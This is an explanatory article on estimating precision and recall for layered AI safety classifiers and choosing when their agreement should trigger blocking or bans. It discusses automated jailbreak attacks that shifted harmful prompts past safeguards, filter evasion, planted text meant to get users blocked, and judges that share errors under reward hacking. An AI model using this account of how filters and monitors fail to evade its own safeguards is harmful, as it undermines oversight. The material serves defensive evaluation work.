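Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* for social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall, and they focus on recall because estimating it takes far more labels.

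Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels needed. A classifier scores the unflagged comments and sorts them into groups, and people label a random sample from each group. The builder then multiplies each group's harmful share by its size and adds the results to estimate how many harmful comments were missed. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide which sampled comments are harmful. In a simulation, the best version needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling.

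In that simulation, 4.1% of the comments were toxic. When harm is rare, the method works only if the sorting classifier puts most of the missed requests near the top, which people who rewrite requests to get past a filter are trying to prevent. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, automated attacks moved harmful prompts' scores on one probe into the range of harmless prompts. The builder could sort unflagged requests with information that the filter doesn't use, such as user reports or an account's history, but should still label some from the bottom group.

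A cascade leaves part of the table empty, because its second classifier never runs on requests that the first one clears. The builder can fill in that part by running the later stages on a random sample of those requests, without acting on the results.

Test prompts known to be harmful give a second estimate of recall. If both classifiers flag 902 of 1,000 such prompts, the interval for joint recall is about 88% to 92%, but it applies only to prompts of that kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one type of automated attack succeeded 3% of the time against a model protected by a guard, while another succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Any report of recall on test prompts should therefore describe how the prompts were produced.

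### Why the overlap between classifiers overstates recall

Capture-recapture seems to offer a way to estimate total harm without labelling unflagged requests. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the population. For two classifiers that catch *n*₁ and *n*₂ harmful requests, *m* of them in common, the same reasoning gives

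estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The formula requires the two catches to be independent. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests and each classifier catches 600.

| | Independent detections | Correlated detections |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 360 | 480 |
| Only one catches | 480 | 240 |
| Neither catches | 160 | 280 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 750 |
| Recall if both must flag, estimated (true) | 36% (36%) | 64% (48%) |
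| Recall if either may flag, estimated (true) | 84% (84%) | 96% (72%) |

In the second column, the classifiers tend to catch the same obvious requests and miss the same disguised ones. The large overlap makes it look as though few harmful requests went undetected, so the formula gives a total of 750 and overstates every recall by a third. It estimates that 30 harmful requests got past both classifiers, when 280 did. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that public health researchers often have the same problem, because a person who appears on one list is more likely to appear on another.

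If each classifier really has a recall of 95%, as in the running example, the error is small, because the overlap can exceed its independent value by at most about 5%. But a builder who uses capture-recapture doesn't yet know the recall, and classifiers that miss a lot of harm can overlap as much as classifiers that miss very little.

The builder must also remove false alarms before applying the formula. Each classifier in the running example flags 10,949 requests, and with a phi of 0.1 they share about 1,911 flags. Putting those raw counts into the formula gives an estimate of about 63,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000.

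*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two text classifiers that searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The Chapman estimator, a version of the formula adjusted for small samples, gives (50 × 57)/31 − 1, or about 91 markets, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. Together the searches found 75, so the estimate implies they missed about 16. The paper uses the estimate as a diagnostic rather than a total, because positive dependence between the searches would make it too low. The interval also assumes independence, so it doesn't include that uncertainty.

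One solution is to estimate the total number of harmful requests under several degrees of dependence, measured by the odds ratio. This is the number that both classifiers catch times the number that neither catches, divided by the product of the numbers that only one or only the other catches. It equals 1 under independence. In the correlated example, the builder can see that both classifiers caught 480 requests and that each caught another 120 alone. An odds ratio of 1 implies that neither caught 30 requests, and an odds ratio of 10 implies 300. Recall when either classifier can flag a request is then between 71% and 96%, which includes the true 72%. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals that require only limits on the dependence, though the user still has to justify those limits.

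Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, avoid the assumption by making one of the two catches a random sample, drawn without regard to the other. They used it to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, combining hospital reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. For a filter, the estimate is simplest in this form:

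total harmful = confirmed detections + (harmful requests in the sample that the filter missed)/(share of traffic sampled).

At the 0.88% base rate for harassment, one classifier with 95% recall would miss 4,400 of 88,000 harmful items. A 1% sample would contain about 44 of these, enough to place recall between roughly 94% and 96%. In the running example, the classifier misses only 50 harmful requests, so a 1% sample would contain 0.5 of them on average. The method removes the bias, but measuring recall for rare harm would still take far more than the 100,000 labels in that sample.

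### Reference labels can hide shared false alarms

Builders often use a strong language model to label test requests, because human labeling is slow and expensive. If that model makes the same mistakes as the classifiers, it will count their shared false alarms as correct detections.

The table of live traffic contains 1,911 unanimous flags, of which 902 are harmful. If the reference model labels all 902 correctly but also labels 60% of the 1,009 shared false alarms as harmful, the filter's measured precision is 79%, while its true precision is 47%. An error rate that high is plausible because two classifiers have already misclassified these requests, so a third model would probably find them difficult too.

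Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used language models to grade other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against true answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction calculated for one model may not hold for another. So a builder who measures the reference model's error rate on one classifier's flags can't assume the same rate for another classifier's flags, and certainly not for requests that both classifiers flag.

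Choosing a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised grading models from different vendors. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of this may come from the labels, since the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions. The paper couldn't separate the possible causes.

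Human reviewers also make labeling errors, which matter most among unflagged requests. If a reviewer wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a sample of 30,000 unflagged requests will produce about 30 apparent misses. Scaled up to all traffic, those 30 become an estimate of about 10,000 missed requests, ten times the actual number of harmful requests. A second reviewer should therefore read every unflagged request that the first one calls harmful.

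If the builder knows the reviewers' error rates, a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) can correct for their errors. The formula assumes that, among requests with the same true answer, the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's. Harmless requests that look dangerous are likely to cause both to make mistakes, so the correction is least reliable for the false alarms that matter most here.

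Automated judges may also refuse to grade a reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, mostly ones that a second judge rated harmful. Counting these refusals as "not harmful" would have understated the success rate of one type of attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

### What agreement cannot reveal without labels

It would be convenient to estimate shared errors from the classifiers' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is impossible without an outside reference or further assumptions. Leaving out constant differences between judges, they write each judge's score as

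score = true quality + that judge's error.

Let *h* be any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero. Adding *h* to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the error the judges share by *h*, but leaves every score and every measure of disagreement between the judges the same. We therefore can't determine the size of the shared error from the scores.

Suppose three classifiers all give the toxicology student's question a harm score of 0.9. They made no error if the correct score is 0.9, but they share an error of 0.8 if it is 0.1. We can't tell which is true from their agreement, and adding more classifiers doesn't help if they also give a score of 0.9.

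Afrin and Shihab also show that an unreliable reference has the opposite effect from a related one. If its mistakes are independent of the judges' errors, it makes those errors appear more correlated than they are, because each mistake makes every judge look wrong on the same item. The builder can correct this with two references whose mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The builder measures one judge's errors against the first reference and another judge's against the second, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. The references' mistakes cancel on average.

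Finding two such references is difficult. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate model, but no exact checker exists for harmful intent. When they compared two learned references from different model families, the correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that the two references tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders, so they can't both be good measures of quality on those prompts.

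Researchers can count some shared errors without labels by testing models on contradictory claims. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which the two models accept the same false claim.

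The bound misses errors that don't produce a contradiction. In an example from the paper, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. These contradictions reveal 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct answer. After adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those made by probes.

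A builder could try this on language models used as classifiers by asking each one, separately, whether a request is harmful and whether it is harmless. But a model that consistently misclassifies the toxicology question as a request to make poison will answer "yes" and then "no", so the test won't reveal the error. The test can therefore show that a pair of classifiers has a problem, but it can't rule one out.

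Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. On a familiar dataset, it ranked a shared error above a correct judgment about 82% of the time, but on unfamiliar datasets it did so only 64% to 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Such a detector could help reviewers decide which unanimous flags to read first. Precision estimates should still come from a random sample, because a sample chosen for likely errors would make the filter look less precise than it is.

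### Test the assembled filter

The study of seven safeguards by Alotaibi and Ahmed shows how much a result depends on what the tester holds fixed. They used automated attacks to look for failures on 100 harmful behaviours, and they distinguish three quantities:

- how often the same behaviour gets past two safeguards when the attack adapts to each one separately;
- how often two safeguards fail on the same prompt;
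- how often attacks succeed against the whole system.

The formula based on phi describes only the second. Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same behaviours but to different prompts, and each would then stop the prompts that get past the other.

Some behaviours are easier to obtain from the model than others, so some correlation is expected even without safeguards. To measure it for the first quantity, they ran the same attack three times on the unprotected model. The average phi between two runs was 0.62. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, phi between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026. The typical margin of error was several times larger, so no pair was clearly more correlated than the unprotected runs. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model produced each behaviour removed 71% of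 the average correlation.

This means only that the test didn't show that similarity between particular safeguards caused their shared failures, not that the safeguards failed independently. A builder who measured a phi of 0.6 without a baseline might have replaced one of them for no benefit. The baseline needs several runs. On a second model, the first two runs gave a phi of 0.50, and a third run brought the average down to 0.30.

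The test on shared prompts needed the same kind of control. Two safeguards blocked none of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the unprotected model's replies. This gave them a phi of 1.000, which could be mistaken for a perfect shared weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared an any-flag system, in which any one safeguard could block a reply, with predictions from its parts. When the safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one caused a refusal on 60, for an estimated false-refusal rate of 0.60. The rate would have been 0.81 if the safeguards' refusals had been independent, so they overlapped considerably. But the assembled system refused 83 of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

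The estimate for harmful requests was also too optimistic. Without the guard model, attacks on the assembled system succeeded on 57% of behaviours, compared with the 47% estimated from the separate results.

Classifiers that only read a finished text and return a verdict should not affect one another, so the builder can calculate the result of any voting rule from their recorded verdicts on the same items. If one classifier sees another's output, or part of the system rewrites the request or stops the reply early, the builder needs to run the complete filter on both the harmless and harmful test sets.

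## Decide which actions should require agreement

A harmless user barely notices a few seconds' delay but may lose months of work to an account ban, so a ban should require much stronger evidence. The builder can calculate how much evidence each action needs by comparing the harm of taking it against a harmless request with the harm of failing to take it against a harmful one.

### The cost rule

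Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average, because it is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Not acting costs *p* × *M* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive this rule for any yes/no classifier. The rule can favour acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. In his figures, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of a legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should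 then refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes 3.8%, but a $50 payment only once it passes 23%.

Both costs are differences between acting and not acting, and Elkan warns that people often measure them from inconsistent starting points. The starting point matters for bans because the filter may have already blocked the harmful reply. In that case, failing to ban the user only leaves that person free to try again, so the cost of a miss is much lower for the ban than for the block, even though the request is the same.

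The table below applies the rule to the running example, with two classifiers and a phi of 0.1 among harmless requests. The cost ratios are illustrative.

| Action | *A* : *M* | Minimum probability of harm | Only one flags (0.5% harmful) | Both flag (47% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Blocking a reply | 1 : 20 | 4.8% | Don't act | Act |
| Account ban | 9 : 1 | 90% | Don't act | Don't act |

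One flag is enough for extra review if a miss is at least 190 times as bad as an unnecessary review. A ban needs agreement, but even two flags aren't enough here, because more than half of the users with two flags are harmless. Two flags would justify a ban if the classifiers' errors were independent, but a phi of only 0.01 between those errors would put the probability that a user is harmful just below the minimum for a ban.

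Ling and Sheng note that the rule needs accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't produce. The builder can instead group requests by the verdicts they received and use the measured share of harmful requests in each group. The builder can easily pick the wrong group, though. Of all the requests one classifier flags, 8.7% are harmful, but of those that an equally good second classifier passes, only 0.5% are.

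Doubling the base rate has the same effect on the decision as doubling the weight given to a miss, so flagging a more common harm, such as harassment, may not require agreement.

### A graded response

The builder can require different levels of agreement for different actions. One flag can be enough to trigger a closer check, while every classifier must flag a request before it can put an account at risk. In *HeteroGuard*, the share of harmful replies rose with the number of flags, which supports basing the action on how many classifiers agree.

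Suppose the closer check is a slower model that reads the whole exchange. Among requests that only one classifier flagged, it stops 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. When both classifiers flag a request, the filter blocks the reply and a human reviewer decides whether to ban the user. Reviewers ban the user in 90% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, suppose each request comes from a different user.

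| Verdicts | Response | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flags | Answer at once | 2.5 answered | 9,980,011 unaffected |
| Only one flags | Hold the reply for a closer check | 85.5 blocked, 9.5 answered | 17,800 delayed, 180 blocked |
| Both flag | Block the reply, then review the account | 902.5 blocked, 812 users banned | 1,009 blocked, 50 users banned |

The model answers 12 harmful requests, compared with 97.5 if the filter ignored single flags. Acting on single flags also wrongly blocks 180 more replies and briefly delays about 17,800 harmless users. Human review cuts the number of wrongful bans from 1,009 to 50, and 94% of bans are then correct. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless cases, only 80% of bans would be correct, below the 90% minimum. The 188 harmful users who escape a ban can try again, but nearly all of them had their first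 request blocked. Those missed bans should not count against the recall budget for blocking.

A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, shows why reviewers need the full context. The user, a cybersecurity recruiter, says they had pasted in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve simulated attacks. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form reply. Nobody has confirmed the recruiter's story, but such résumés are full of words that could set off several classifiers at once.

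OpenAI's responses to violations vary in severity. *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as a notice that gives the user a chance to change, and says continued violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. In cases of possible violence, OpenAI investigates more thoroughly, using structured criteria to judge the risk, before it decides whether to contact the police.

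Such a system can catch a harmful user at one step and miss them at the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged and banned an account in June 2025 but didn't refer its owner to the police. Canadian police allege that the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But this case would count as a success when measuring recall for flags or bans, so the builder should measure recall separately for each action.

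OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without one, we can't tell from the number whether OpenAI now refers users on weaker evidence.

### Bluesky's high precision and low recall

Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, also varies the severity of its responses. By default, the app only adds a visible label to artistic nudes, shows a warning for graphic media, and hides pornography from users' feeds. Moderators can also remove a post. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that the median pornography label appeared 5.5 seconds after the post, while the median removal took 8.5 hours. They interpret the longer delay as a sign of human oversight.

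Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed that 837 were harmful, a precision of 83.7%. The sample drew about equally from nine categories, but most of Bluesky's labels are for pornography, and every pornography label they checked was correct. Weighting each category by how often Bluesky used it gives a precision of about 95%.

Recall was much lower, at 22.2%. Among 1,000 random posts, Singh and colleagues found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled only six. With so few harmful posts, the 95% interval is wide, from 9% to 42%. Seventeen of the 27 belonged to categories that Bluesky mostly labels by hand, and it had labelled none of them. Moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or the system has flagged for review.

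Bluesky doesn't require several classifiers to agree, but the strict thresholds for its automated labels had a similar effect. Singh and colleagues ran 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones through a public version of Bluesky's rules. The rules left 289 of them unlabelled, and 36 of those were harmful. The image classifier had given 22 of the 36 a fairly high score that was still below the threshold. In the other 14, it had detected something suggestive that no rule used.

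These posts are a good case for a graded response. Hiding all 289 would wrongly hide seven out of every eight. Sending them to a reviewer would be worthwhile if missing a harmful post were at least seven times as bad as having someone review a harmless one.

### People who try to avoid detection

The recall figures in the running example are for people who don't try to get past the filter. Under the all-must-agree rule, a person who does try has to escape only one classifier. Joint recall against any given attack is therefore at most the recall of the classifier that does worst against it. Adding classifiers can't raise this limit and may lower it by giving attackers another weakness to look for.

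Suppose an attack cuts one classifier's recall to 40% and leaves the other's at 95%. If their misses are independent, both classifiers flag 380 of the 1,000 harmful requests and only one flags another 590. The graded design blocks the 380 and sends the 590 to the closer check. If that check stops 90% of them, the filter blocks about 911 in all, so the attack mainly helps the attacker avoid the ban. Blocking every request that at least one classifier flags would stop 970.

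This depends on the closer check catching disguised requests that got past one of the classifiers. The builder should test it on attacks that have already defeated one of them, and include several kinds of attack, because success rates varied widely by method in the seven-safeguard study.

The all-must-agree rule can also make it harder for an attacker to get harmless users blocked, perhaps by planting text in a document that those users will paste into a request. The planted text has to set off every classifier instead of just one, as under the any-flag rule, and this is harder if the classifiers have different weaknesses. The protection matters most for severe actions, since few attackers would bother to cause a two-second delay.

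### Apple's design for detecting abuse images

Apple planned for such attacks in a system for finding known child sexual abuse images in iCloud photo libraries. Apple (2021), in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, describes how several checks had to agree before the company would disable an account:

1. At least two child safety organisations under different governments had to supply the same image's hash, a short code that stays the same after resizing or cropping. One government therefore couldn't add an image to the database by itself.
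2. The user's photos had to produce more than a set number of matches, initially expected to be 30, before Apple could see any of them.
3. A second, independent kind of hash had to confirm the matches. Its purpose was to reject harmless images that someone had altered to fool the first.
4. A human reviewer had to confirm that low-resolution versions showed abuse. Only then would Apple disable the account and file a report.

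Apple found three false matches when it compared 100 million harmless photos with the database. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target even for a library of more than five million photos. But a user may keep 30 edited copies of one photo, and a hash designed to recognise edited copies could falsely match them all. The one-in-a-trillion figure, like the product rule, therefore assumes independence, and the second hash and the reviewer are meant to catch cases where that assumption fails.

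Apple delayed the system in September 2021 after widespread criticism and dropped it in December 2022 without having launched it. KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* quotes the company as saying, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports Apple's explanation that it had found no practical way to scan photos without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple also feared that a tool for one kind of content would create demand to search for others, such as political activity. Requiring more checks to agree can make a wrongful report very unlikely, but it doesn't address objections to the scanning itself.

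Apple has since faced lawsuits over the harm it doesn't detect. A judge dismissed one in July 2026 and said protecting children was a job for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that West Virginia's separate case will continue in state court.

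### Whether catastrophic harms call for high recall instead

Some harms are so severe that requiring agreement before blocking a reply looks reckless. Ling and Sheng weigh missing a bomb on a plane against searching an innocent passenger. Few people would want two scanners to agree before anyone opened the bag, and a reply that helps with a nerve agent could be at least as dangerous as a bomb.

The cost rule supports this view for blocking if a miss is at least 190 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Most people who ask for such help would never carry out an attack, so the expected harm from a miss is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that the answer leads to one. If an attack is as bad as a billion wrongful refusals, even a one-in-a-million chance makes a miss as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, so one flag is enough to block the request.

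If a miss were more than four million times as bad as a refusal, the same argument would justify refusing every request, because about one in four million of the requests that neither classifier flags is harmful. A builder who believes a miss is that bad should consider removing the subject from the product, because no combination of these classifiers would make it safe enough.

The main objection to blocking on any flag is that wrongful refusals also do harm, and enough of them can lead an operator to weaken the filter. In the running example, this policy would refuse about 19,000 harmless requests in 10 million. Most would come from people with a legitimate interest in the subject, such as toxicologists and their students, some of whom work on preventing the same harm.

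In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded to complaints about false alarms by announcing that it would get second opinions from language models on some content and require multiple reviewers to agree on more removals. Within months, it had halved its mistakes in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta had also raised its classifiers' thresholds and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from requiring agreement.

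The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean higher precision. Total removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, and if wrongful removals also fell by half, precision would stay the same. Meta reported that violating content remained about as common as before for most types of violation, which suggests that removing less did limited damage.

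Meta first published worldwide precision figures later that year. In the third quarter, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). However, second opinions may become less independent. Language models took over about half of Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people do, but that doesn't show whether two models would make the same errors.

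Meta's changes mostly concerned ordinary speech, and the company said it would keep focusing on severe violations, so the changes are weak evidence that an AI developer would weaken a filter for nerve agents. A company can also respond to false alarms by building a better filter, as Anthropic did when it cut its refusals by improving its classifiers.

The risk that the operator will weaken the filter still belongs in the calculation. With independent misses, the any-flag rule catches 99.75% of harmful requests in the running example and the all-must-agree rule catches 90.25%. If the extra false alarms from the any-flag rule make the operator more than 9.5 percentage points likelier to switch the filter off, its expected recall is lower than that of the all-must-agree rule. A builder who needs high recall can reduce that risk by making each false alarm less disruptive. Holding a reply after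 one flag, then releasing it a few seconds later once a closer check finds it harmless, gives users much less reason to complain than refusing outright.
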